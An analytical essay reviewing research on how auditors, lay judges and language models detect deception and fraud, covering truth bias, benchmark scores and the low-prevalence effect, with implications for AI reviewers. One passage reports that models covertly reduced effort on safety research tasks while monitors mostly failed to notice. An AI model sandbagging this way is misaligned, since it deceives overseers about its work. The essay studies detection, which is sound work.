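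Managers write the description of the company that auditors check. *Effects of framing on auditor decisions* (Johnson, Jamal and Berryman, 1991) uses the term framing for descriptions whose wording influences the decisions of auditors and investors. For example, a retailer whose existing stores sell less each year can still increase its total sales by opening new ones, and management can then describe the company as growing fast. An auditor who accepts that description will expect inventory to grow too, and will see a warehouse full of unsellable goods as preparation for next year rather than as a discrepancy.

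*Detecting Framing Effects in Financial Statements* (Jamal, Johnson and Berryman, 1995) examined whether auditors who recognize management's frame also find the fraud behind it. In this study too, 24 partners reviewed four cases, so the two papers may draw on the same experiment. Partners who tried out several interpretations of the figures recognized the frame in all four cases but missed the fraud each time. Those who converted the accounts into a standard form and added up the questionable items, as auditing standards require, found both the frame and the fraud in every case.

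Auditors need to add up small errors because a manager can spread a fraud across several of them. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million and its auditor ignores anything below $500,000. If four estimates are each $400,000 too favorable, an auditor who considers them one at a time will pass all four, even though together they add $1.6 million, or 16% of the reported profit. The direction of the errors can also be evidence of fraud. If honest errors raise profit as often as they lower it, four independent errors would all raise it only one time in 16. But honest managers can be optimistic, so a one-sided pattern suggests fraud but doesn't prove it.

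The partners who added up the items may simply have been better auditors, since they seem to have chosen their own approach. An experiment that assigned partners to one approach or the other would settle this.

Management can also influence how an auditor judges a misstatement the auditor has already found. *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, by Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle, distinguishes excuses, which make a misstatement look unintentional, from justifications, which make it look appropriate. Blaming a new clerk for recording a sale in the wrong month is an excuse. Arguing that the sale belonged in that month because the customer had already agreed to buy is a justification. Either one gives the auditor an innocent explanation, which still needs checking however confidently the manager delivers it.

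### Prompting auditors to think about goals

Simon tested whether auditors do better when prompted to use the strategy. The 85 participants, who averaged about two and a half years of experience, read a case based on a real fraud, with a list of red flags and a set of financial ratios. About half then listed up to three goals that might lead management to commit fraud, and noted which red flags and ratios fitted each goal. Finally, all participants listed the ways they thought management could be committing fraud.

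The prompted auditors listed an average of 2.26 possibilities that matched the actual fraud, compared with 1.61 for the others. They did not list significantly more possibilities overall (4.05 compared with 3.91), so the prompt made their suspicions more accurate. They also spent about ten minutes longer on the case, which may explain some of the benefit. Asking auditors to first write down their expectations made no significant difference.

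Auditors who had listed more of the relevant possibilities went on to propose more checks that could expose the fraud. Simon found no such link for auditors who merely rated the overall risk of fraud as high. To know which records to examine, an auditor needs a specific idea of what management might be doing, not just a vague sense that something is wrong. But Simon asked all the participants to look for fraud and gave them only a fraudulent company, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking about goals would also lead auditors to accuse honest clients.

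### Telling a lie from a mistake

If the strategy comes from everyday life, people without accounting training should be able to use it in simple situations. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested this with a two-player game. The sender sees the true state of something and reports it, truthfully or not, and the receiver accepts or challenges the report. A bigger exaggeration earns the sender more if the receiver accepts it, but is less plausible. The receiver is penalized for challenging a truthful report.

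In Oey and colleagues' model, the value of challenging a report r is proportional to

Σₖ U(challenge; r, k) × P(r | k) × P(k)

The sum runs over every possible true state k. P(k) is how common that state is, P(r | k) is how likely a sender who saw k would be to report r, and U is what the receiver gains or loses by challenging. The sender's goals affect P(r | k). A sender who profits from high numbers may turn a 3 into a 7 but has no reason to do the reverse. A report of 7 therefore deserves more suspicion than a report of 3, even if the numbers are equally common.

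Participants reasoned roughly in this way. They chose which reports to challenge based on the sender's goals and how common each true state was. But senders also tailored their lies to what the receiver believed, even when the senders knew that belief was false. Likewise, a fraudster who expects an auditor to look for suspiciously good results can report modestly good ones.

People did much worse when they had to separate deceit from honest error. In *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019), 180 people considered a suspect with a 10% chance of being a mob hitman. Two police inspectors reported on him. If honest, each inspector was right 95% of the time, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

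Suppose both inspectors say that the suspect is not the hitman. Honest inspectors would agree on this about 81% of the time. Corrupt ones would say it only if he was the hitman, which has a probability of 10%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they are corrupt is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.81) ≈ 0.0135

The probability of corruption should fall from 10% to just over 1%, because the inspectors have said what honest inspectors would be expected to say. Participants' estimates rose instead, and only 10% of participants recognized that the probability had fallen. When the inspectors contradicted each other, they could not both be lying about the same fact, yet participants still put the probability of corruption at 25% on average. Participants reasoned better once they had heard from independent witnesses.

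In most of these errors, participants were too suspicious, whereas the audit partners were not suspicious enough. One likely reason is that Pilditch and colleagues told participants about the possible corruption, while the partners had no such warning. The experiment was also a short puzzle about invented people, and it supplied every probability that an auditor would have to estimate.

### What this predicts for AI reviewers

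Language models have learned from a great deal of text about motives, lies and accounting. If the partners failed only because they did not know enough accounting, a model that knows more should recognize a suspicious discrepancy and identify the method behind it. If reviewers also fail because they do not ask who benefits from a discrepancy, models should find contradictions but often misread them. If a document contains no discrepancy, the strategy cannot work, so models should approve it just as people do.

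Liu and colleagues provide the closest test so far. Their AuditFraudBench, published in June 2026, contains 295 items from cases against 84 companies. They built it by matching enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, with the companies' original reports and, where possible, the corrected versions. They used a language model to help select the cases and extract the facts, and people checked some of the results.

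These misstatements come from real companies, whereas most tests of AI peer review use planted errors, but not every case is clearly deliberate. MQ Associates, for example, is listed as violating rules on records, controls and reports, which a company can break without intending to deceive anyone.

The eight models performed three tasks:

- **Explaining profits (34 items).** The model received the figures a company had first reported, the restated figures and management's explanation of its results. It had to judge whether the explanation accounted for the difference between the two sets of figures.
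- **Judging a passage (294 items).** The model received only a passage from the company's original report and had to say whether it was misleading.
- **Naming the method (295 items).** The model received a description of the misconduct and had to choose one of five categories, such as recording revenue at the wrong time or manipulating an estimate.

| Model | Explaining profits | Judging a passage | Naming the method |
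|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 6.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1% | 5.8% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 100% | 6.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 97.1% | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 5.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 97.1% | 9.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 4.1% | 50.5% |

These results do not establish that the models are nearly perfect when they have the restated figures or nearly useless when they have only the passage, although they appear to at first.

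### Why neither score measures sensitivity

Every item in the first two tasks is misleading, so the scores are hit rates with no false alarm rate to set against them.

The ranking of the models could reverse if their false alarm rates were known. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of misleading passages, which gives z(H) = −1.74. If it also flagged 4.1% of honest passages, its sensitivity (d′) would be zero. If it flagged only 0.1% of them, d′ would be −1.74 + 3.09 = 1.35, and its rare accusations would be worth investigating. The reasoning version of Qwen3-32B flagged 24.5% of misleading passages, six times as many as GPT-5.5, but if it flagged the same share of honest passages, it couldn't tell the two apart.

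The labels for the passages also depend on facts that the passages leave out. In one passage, from its 2002 report, the media company Tribune states that revenues rose by 2%, or $131 million, and attributes the rise to improvements in publishing, broadcasting and other businesses. Liu and colleagues label the passage misleading because two Tribune newspapers had inflated their circulation figures. The passage does not mention circulation fraud, and an honest media company could have written the same words.

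Like the two inspectors' statements, which honest inspectors would also have made, such a passage gives a reader little reason to suspect deceit. If honest and fraudulent companies are equally likely to write it, the probability of fraud stays at the base rate, so where fraud is rare, "not misleading" is usually the right answer. Newer models might reason better, but they could not infer a particular fraud from a passage with no trace of it, because they would still lack the source data.

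A different problem with the near-perfect scores is that a model could reach them without understanding what had gone wrong. Managers wrote their explanations before the restatement, so the explanations could hardly account for it, and a model could reject every one on that basis. The same would be true at an honest company that later corrected an innocent mistake.

### What the models gave as reasons

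The models' explanations are more informative than their scores, although Liu and colleagues discuss only a few in detail. MQ Associates restated a 2002 profit of $1.2 million as a loss of $3.7 million because it had set aside too little for the gap between what it billed and what it would collect. Management's explanation concerned growth between 1997 and 2000. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected it because it covered the wrong years, but did not identify the accounting problem. An expert given only net income and an unrelated remark about growth could not have identified the problem with any confidence either.

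The models' verdicts on Premier are a better test of the intentional stance. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash both called the bank's passage misleading, which matched the label. They cited its figures of about $62 million in total assets and $332 million in loans, which cannot both be right because a bank's loans are part of its assets.

Managers who want a bank to look healthy gain nothing by understating its assets by hundreds of millions of dollars. The discrepancy is much more likely to come from a misprint or an error in copying the text into the test. GPT-5.5's explanation included the possibility that the passage might be erroneous rather than misleading, but neither model's explanation addressed who would benefit from the discrepancy. Both models reached the right verdict by treating a probable mistake as a sign of deceit.

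GPT-5.5 made a different error with a passage in which MQ Associates said that its number of centers had grown more slowly than its market. It treated this as balanced disclosure and judged the passage not misleading. Such an admission is weak evidence of honesty, because a company loses little by being frank about something harmless. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 looks for false statements rather than missing information. That describes its explanations well, but the test required a true-or-false answer and gave it no way to look for what was missing. An auditor could have asked for the company's collection records.

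Even when the models were shown the misconduct, they named the method correctly in only 42% to 52% of cases, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common category. Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash classified Tribune's fictitious newspaper sales as a revenue fraud, while the official answer was a misleading narrative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the categories is unclear, and in the passage task they describe the same fraud as having overstated revenues.

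None of the three tasks tests whether a model can tell deliberate deception from honest error. Such a test would need to include honest companies whose accounts contain ordinary mistakes, along with the records an auditor would normally have. Researchers could then ask half the models to consider management's goals, as Simon did with auditors, and count the frauds the models caught and the honest companies they accused.

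Reviewers of AI agents' work have the same difficulty, because a failed task can look the same whether the agent couldn't do better or was holding back. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly failed to notice when a model reduced its effort on safety research without saying so.

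## Assuming that the author is honest

Asking who benefits from a discrepancy helps only a reviewer who has already considered deception, and most readers believe what they read until something makes them doubt it. Researchers have measured this tendency for decades, mostly with deliberate lies, and disagree about whether it is a fixed default or a reasonable guess.

### Belief first, suspicion later

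The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that listeners passively accept statements by default, either because the possibility of a lie never occurs to them or because they have too little evidence to stop believing. Suspicion needs a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with a known fact or a warning from a colleague, and the trigger must be strong enough to cross a threshold. The listener then looks for evidence before deciding whether the speaker lied.

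Assuming honesty usually works well. Levine and his colleagues found that most people rarely lie and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so someone who believes every statement will usually be right and will make mistakes mainly on the lies. Researchers measure this tendency to believe, called truth bias, by presenting people with equal numbers of truths and lies and calculating the percentage they judge honest. Anything above 50% indicates a truth bias.

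Someone with a strong truth bias recognizes more truths than lies, so their accuracy depends on what they hear. If p is the share of honest messages, T the share of truths judged correctly and L the share of lies judged correctly, then

accuracy = p × T + (1 − p) × L

When T is larger than L, accuracy rises with p, even though the listener has become no better at telling lies from truths.

### How often people are right

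*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

In signal detection terms, a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39% give a sensitivity (d′) and a threshold (c) of about 0.2 each. The average judge could barely tell lies from truths and leaned slightly toward believing people. Groups of judges who caught more lies also tended to reject more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were rather than in how well they could detect lies.

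Of the judges, 2,842 had jobs that should have given them practice at detecting lies, such as law enforcement, but they also did only slightly better than chance. This is less surprising if speakers show few clear signs of lying, because experience cannot teach people to read signs that are faint or absent.

### Truth bias as a sensible guess

If the signs are so weak, believing people may be the best policy available. Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that people believe others for this reason. He distinguishes evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, from general knowledge of the situation, such as how often salespeople lie. People rely on evidence about the statement when it is informative and fall back on general knowledge when it is not. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, this usually produces a truth bias, but it should produce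 a lie bias where people expect lies.

Bayes' theorem shows why such a strategy can be reasonable:

odds of a lie after seeing a cue = odds before × (share of liars who show the cue / share of honest people who show it)

Suppose one speaker in ten lies, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 9, and liars look away twice as often as honest people. After a speaker looks away, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%, so "honest" is still the better guess. If liars and honest people look away equally often, the cue doesn't change the odds, and the listener can rely only on how common lying is.

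Street, Bischof and colleagues tested this in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (2015). They asked 80 people to judge whether players of a trivia game were lying when they denied cheating. The players were invented, so the study tested planted cues rather than real deception. Participants first learned how informative four cues were, including a higher-pitched voice and pauses within sentences. Some cues appeared mostly with lies, some mostly with truths, and some equally with both. Participants then learned either that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, or that it was so hard that most must have cheated.

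When a cue was useless, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of the denials honest, compared with 41% for those who thought it was hard. The more informative the cue, the less difference the description of the game made. Participants' expectations gave them a truth bias or a lie bias, mainly when they had little other evidence.

### What separates the two accounts

Street points out that police officers, who expect people to lie to them, tend to judge too many statements false. This lie bias is hard to explain if belief is a fixed default. If disbelief meant overriding a default, it should take extra time and effort, but in several experiments people disbelieved as quickly as they believed. In another experiment, the truth bias shrank when people could answer "unsure", which suggests that some "honest" verdicts were guesses.

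Levine's theory can account for some of this, because being told that most players cheated could count as a trigger. Street objects that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads someone to judge that a person is lying can count as one. He proposes a sharper test, in which people expect lies and the share of lies then increases. Their accuracy should rise if they are guessing from context and fall if they believe by default.

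The experiments also don't show whether people would consider deception unprompted, because an experimenter who asks "Is this person lying?" has already raised the possibility. They show how people decide once they are considering it, and Street's account explains those decisions better than Levine's. Auditors and peer reviewers are closer to the unprompted case. Nobody asks them to say whether each statement is a lie, so Levine's theory may still be right about them.

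### From a minute of talk to a document

The typical message in Bond and DePaulo's collection lasted 52 seconds, and most judges saw and heard the speaker. An auditor has weeks to reread a document and compare it with bank statements, so the 54% figure is not an estimate of how often auditors detect fraud.

People judge honesty much more accurately when they have better evidence. Street describes a 2013 experiment in which participants knew each speaker's incentive, which perfectly predicted whether the speaker lied. Their accuracy was nearly perfect, but it fell to just under 80% when they could also observe the speaker's behavior, because they gave weight to that less reliable cue. This suggests that, for a document reviewer, records and motives are better evidence than an impression of the author's sincerity.

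Research on written lies is only a partial substitute. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 computer models that classified written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. Their average accuracy was 74%, adjusted to an even mix of truths and lies. But the most common material was fake reviews, followed by descriptions of past experiences. Nearly two thirds of the research reports dealt with fabrication, although everyday deception more often mixes lies into a mostly true story, as false company accounts do. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

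The accuracy figures therefore don't transfer to long documents, but the tendency to begin by believing might. That tendency could explain why the audit partners missed all those frauds, but so could gaps in accounting knowledge, which is Johnson and colleagues' explanation. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

### What this predicts for AI reviewers

Language models learn from text in which most people mean what they say. If this has taught them to believe statements by default, they should judge too many statements honest in every setting. If they instead guess from context, as Street's participants did, they should judge too many statements dishonest in settings where people commonly lie. Either way, they should have trouble telling lies from honest statements when the statements contain few useful cues, whatever threshold they use for calling a statement a lie.

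The earliest models judged messages true more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected almost 1,000 judgments from people and from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People judged 59% to 64% of the messages true, depending on the question, and the models judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 also showed no suspicion of deception when the question didn't mention it. This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing whether models assume honesty by default.

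*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the combined figures for the models. With a neutral question, the models caught 1% of the lies and wrongly flagged 0.25% of the truths. When the prompt stated that half the messages were lies, they caught 45% and wrongly flagged 22%. Yet their sensitivity barely changed, from about 0.5 to 0.6. Both sensitivity estimates are rough because they pool several models, and the 0.5 is based on very few flagged messages. Still, most of the missed detections came from an extreme threshold for calling a message a lie.

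### Do reasoning models believe less?

Barkett and colleagues then tested newer models in June 2025, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Eight models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them deliberate fakes, under three prompts. In the three main pairs of models, the reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for the others.

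The table gives each model's average over the three prompts, with sensitivity and threshold calculated from those averages.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Judged honest | Fakes caught | Honest reviews flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 91% | 16% | 2% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 55% | 65% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 67% | 42% | 24% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
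| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 45% | 69% | 41% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 55% | 47% | 42% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 79% | 28% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Truth bias is a poor guide to how well a model detects fakes. GPT-4.1 had by far the strongest bias, yet it separated fake from honest reviews about as well as o3. It needed much more evidence before calling a review fake. DeepSeek V3 had almost no bias because it was nearly guessing. Ranking these models by truth bias alone would therefore put V3 well above GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's sensitivity could be off by a few tenths, since it wrongly flagged only six honest reviews in 300 judgments.

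Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts the tendency to judge statements true. That fits the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs, but R1 judged far more statements true than V3 did. They also connect truth bias with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, but that explanation is weak here because the prompts contained no user opinion. A high threshold for judging a statement deceptive would produce the same numbers.

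Fake hotel reviews may also be unusually easy to detect. Loconte and colleagues point out that in this widely used collection, the honest reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fakes. A model could sort the reviews correctly by recognizing the two groups of writers, without detecting dishonesty. The models may also have seen the collection in training, since it has been public since 2011.

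### When the lie is a true statement

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried to remove such shortcuts. They asked people to write arguments for a given statement, in German or English, and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. For example, someone who believes the Sun goes around the Earth but argues that the Earth goes around the Sun is deceptive in this sense.

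With a simple prompt, all four models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, called most of these arguments honest. When asked to reason step by step, the smaller models instead called too many deceptive. Larger models such as GPT-4o showed the truth bias with every prompt. No prompt improved detection much. The usual score, F1, combines the share of deceptive arguments caught with the share of flags that are right, and random guessing gives about 0.5. The best prompts scored between 0.53 and 0.57, except for one that scored higher by calling everything deceptive.

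The models' explanations help account for this. The models treated factual correctness and personal opinions as signs of honesty, although the prompt had told them to put the writer's intention ahead of the facts. For an auditor, that would often be a reasonable shortcut, since fraudulent accounts usually contain something false or leave out something important. These writers were also completing an assignment and had little to gain from being believed. The result is a reason for caution about inferring intentions from prose, but less so for documents that a reviewer can check against records.

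### A model that suspected almost everyone

*The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports the clearest reversal. In 12 studies, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. It judged 72% of people honest when they described their feelings about friends, but judged more than three quarters to be lying when they denied cheating under questioning.

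In one of the studies, the model correctly judged 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, a Michigan State University article on the research. The model wrongly accused the other 80.5% of the honest people, so

d′ = z(0.858) − z(0.805) = 1.07 − 0.86 = 0.21

c = −(1.07 + 0.86) / 2 = −0.97

The model's sensitivity of 0.21 almost exactly matches that of the average person in Bond and DePaulo's collection. The recordings were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Neither could reliably tell lies from truths, though the model accused nearly everyone and the people tended to believe the speakers. On some interviews where people were right more than 70% of the time, the model did worse than chance. With a realistic share of liars, its accuracy on those interviews fell to 15.9%, because most of the people it accused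 were honest.

The switch from belief to suspicion fits Street's account better than it fits the idea of a fixed default. Written stories about interrogations often involve guilty suspects, so the model may have learned to associate interrogations with guilt, though the experiments did not test this. If so, it relied on context, but that association was badly wrong for these interviews. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake if the description of its job suggests wrongdoing.

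### Giving a model a theory of deception

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether models detect deception better when they know what to look for. Four models received the core principles of seven theories of deception and, in half the runs, passages from the research literature as well. They made 39,200 judgments of 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating.

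The models' verdicts varied widely with the theory they were given. They judged 88% of the statements honest with truth-default theory, but only 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check. With the verifiability approach, they caught 78% of the lies but wrongly flagged 61% of the truths. With truth-default theory, they caught 13% of the lies and wrongly flagged 11% of the truths. Average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements without evidence, but did little to help them find evidence.

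Even those accuracy figures make the models look better than they were. Of the 700 statements, 416 were honest, so a reviewer who believed every one would have been right 59% of the time. The models were right 55% of the time overall. On average, they judged 58% of the statements honest, which Markowitz and Levine call a truth bias because it is above 50%, but that is almost exactly the share that were honest. The models often misjudged which statements those were.

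Results also depended heavily on the material. According to one theory, truthful accounts contain rich detail and complications. Without the extra passages, the same models, given the same instructions to look for these features, had a sensitivity of about 1.1 on hotel reviews and 0.1 on opinions about friends. This is further reason to doubt that success with hotel reviews reflects a general ability to detect lies.

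### What nobody has tested yet

That experiment was published in August 2026, and the newest models in it were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. There appear to be no published tests of truth bias in the leading models released since then. More capable models may find evidence that older ones missed, but the experiments so far give no reason to assume they will choose a sensible threshold.

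A related test, using images rather than statements, found that fairly recent models have a very high threshold for calling something fake. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on real and computer-generated images of the kind that might serve as legal evidence. In 800 judgments of real images, the models never called one fake, but they caught between 32% and 58% of the fakes, depending on the model. A model that raises no false alarms could probably use a lower threshold without raising too many.

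In all the studies since Markowitz and Hancock's, researchers asked the models directly whether someone was lying or an image was fake. An AI reviewer more often has to judge whether a paper is sound or an agent finished its task, and may never consider deception. If it assumes honesty in those cases, a habit that suits human conversation could cause it to miss deception. To test this, researchers could give models false work reports by coding agents, attach the records of the work, ask only for a review, and count how often the models questioned the agent's honesty.

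## Missing fraud because it is rare

Most people who inspect things for a living learn from the job that problems are very rare. They then miss a larger share of the bad items that do turn up, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Truth-default theory describes a general habit of believing people, whereas this effect depends on how rare bad items are in the work. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images for weapons or tumors, so we can learn more from it about rarity than about deception.

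### Rare weapons and rare cancers

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with volunteers who searched simulated images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported the same pattern in newly trained US airport screeners, who missed a larger share of the threats when at most one simulated bag in twenty contained one than when half did.

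Experience on the job doesn't remove the effect. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour on two occasions. Half of the images contained a gun, knife or bomb on one occasion, and one in eight did on the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline over the hour, even in the group that took no breaks.

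The best evidence from real work comes from medicine. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary screening and 12% in the session, according to Scientific American's account of the research, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The scans were the same, so their difficulty doesn't explain the difference. But the session also differed from ordinary work in other ways, which may explain some of the improvement.

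No one was trying to fool the inspector with any of these targets, as real smugglers do. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, a figure from undercover tests at US airports. The testers deliberately hid the items, so it is unknown how much of that miss rate is due to rarity.

### Rare impostors

Checking an identity document is closer to checking accounts or a research paper. An impostor can present a genuine passport that belongs to someone else. *You shall not pass* points out that light-sensitive strips and other security features don't help in this case. The officer has to notice that the impostor's face doesn't match the photo.

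Papesh and Goldinger (2014) asked people to compare pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatched pairs when 10% of all pairs were mismatched than when 50% were. The effect persisted when participants could correct their last answer or look at a pair again, so hasty answers were not the main cause.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, however, reviews the evidence and lists two studies in which rare mismatches were no harder to detect, even though mismatches were as rare as 2% in one of them. The low-prevalence effect is therefore less certain for identity checks than for luggage. Several of the studies did find that people were less willing to call a pair mismatched when mismatches were rare.

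Officers also make many mistakes when impostors are common. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. As each student came to an officer's desk, a laptop showed the officer a photograph of either that student or another student who looked similar. About half of the photographs were of the wrong person. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6.

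The conditions were easier than real ones because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters had to pick each lookalike from a small, varied group of students. A real impostor can search for a passport whose owner resembles them. The students also didn't know which photograph the officer was seeing, so they had nothing to hide, and the study tested planted mismatches rather than deception.

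In a second test, with older photographs, officers and untrained students averaged 89% correct on mismatched pairs but only 71% on matching ones. Judging pairs to be mismatched that readily would be unworkable at a real counter, where nearly everyone is genuine. If ten of every 1,000 applicants were impostors, an officer with those rates would catch about nine of them and turn away about 287 genuine applicants.

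### Strict thresholds, short searches and missing feedback

Part of the low-prevalence effect comes from a stricter threshold. When targets are rare, inspectors need more evidence before they report one, so both hits and false alarms fall. But by the simple formula for d′, Buser's screeners seemed to become better at telling threats from harmless objects when threats were rare, although they also spent less time on each image. Buser argues that this is implausible and blames the formula, which assumes that suspicion varies as much among harmless bags as among dangerous ones. She estimated that it varies only about 0.65 times as much among harmless bags. With that correction, the change looks like a shift in threshold. However, the estimate comes from comparing the same two conditions, so it doesn't independently test this interpretation.

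Inspectors also give up the search sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-movement research, reports that as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that it contains no target. A shorter search can leave a target unexamined, whereas a stricter threshold can lead people to look at a target and not report it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of people looking for a rare letter among similar ones. Without help, participants missed the letter in 32% of the trials that contained one. They never looked at it in 18% of those trials, and looked at it but did not report it in 14%.

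An auditor can miss fraud by stopping the search too early, for example by never opening the file on a small subsidiary. An auditor with a high threshold for flagging fraud can also read that file, notice an odd contract and decide that it is probably fine. Examining more records would help with the first problem but not the second, because the auditor already had the evidence.

Lack of feedback makes both problems hard to correct. White and colleagues found no relationship between passport officers' accuracy and their length of service, which in some cases exceeded twenty years, and they point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals were no better than other people at matching faces to identity cards, probably in part because they were largely unaware of how often they were wrong. Officers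 usually hear from applicants they wrongly reject, but not from impostors they accept. Similarly, a client accused of fraud will object at once, while a missed fraud may stay hidden for years.

### How much evidence to demand

Some missed fraud is the price of a sensible policy. A reviewer should flag a document when the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

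P(fraud | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(honest | evidence) × cost of a false alarm

Let p be the base rate of fraud, and let the likelihood ratio be the probability of seeing this evidence in a fraudulent document divided by the probability of seeing it in an honest one. Bayes' theorem turns the comparison into a rule:

flag if likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

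Suppose an invoice has no delivery note, and that delivery notes are missing 30 times as often in fraudulent files as in honest ones. If half of all files are fraudulent and missing a fraud costs as much as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag the file, because the ratio only has to exceed 1. If 1% are fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 30 to 99, or a probability of 23%. The file is probably honest despite the strong evidence, and the reviewer should let it through, because the ratio would have to exceed 99. But if missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed 4.95 at the same 1% rate, and the reviewer should flag the file.

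The rule also gives the best threshold, c, for a reviewer whose d′ is known. If the bell curves have equal width, as before, the best c is the natural logarithm of the required ratio, divided by d′. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Base rate | Ratio needed to flag | Frauds missed | Honest documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 18% | 18% |
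| 1 | 1% | 99 | 95% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 78% |
| 20 | 1% | 4.95 | 50% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 18% | 19% |

If 1% of documents are fraudulent and missing a fraud is as bad as accusing an honest person, the ideal reviewer misses 95% of the frauds, because catching more would mean accusing too many honest people. Even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false accusation, the ideal reviewer misses half.

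Keeping the same threshold when fraud becomes rare can be worse than not reviewing at all. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are fraudulent, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20. Approving everything does 2,000 units of harm. A reviewer who keeps the threshold from the top row of the table catches 82 frauds but flags more than 1,800 honest documents, for a total of about 2,190 units. The best threshold reduces the total to about 1,360.

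Medical screening works the same way. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) considers a disease for which a missed case shortens life by half a year and a false alarm by a tenth of that. The best cut-off on the test catches 80% of cases if 10% of the people screened have the disease, but only 42% if 1% have it. So when radiologists miss more cases because disease is rarer, as Evans and colleagues' did, they are not necessarily showing poor judgment.

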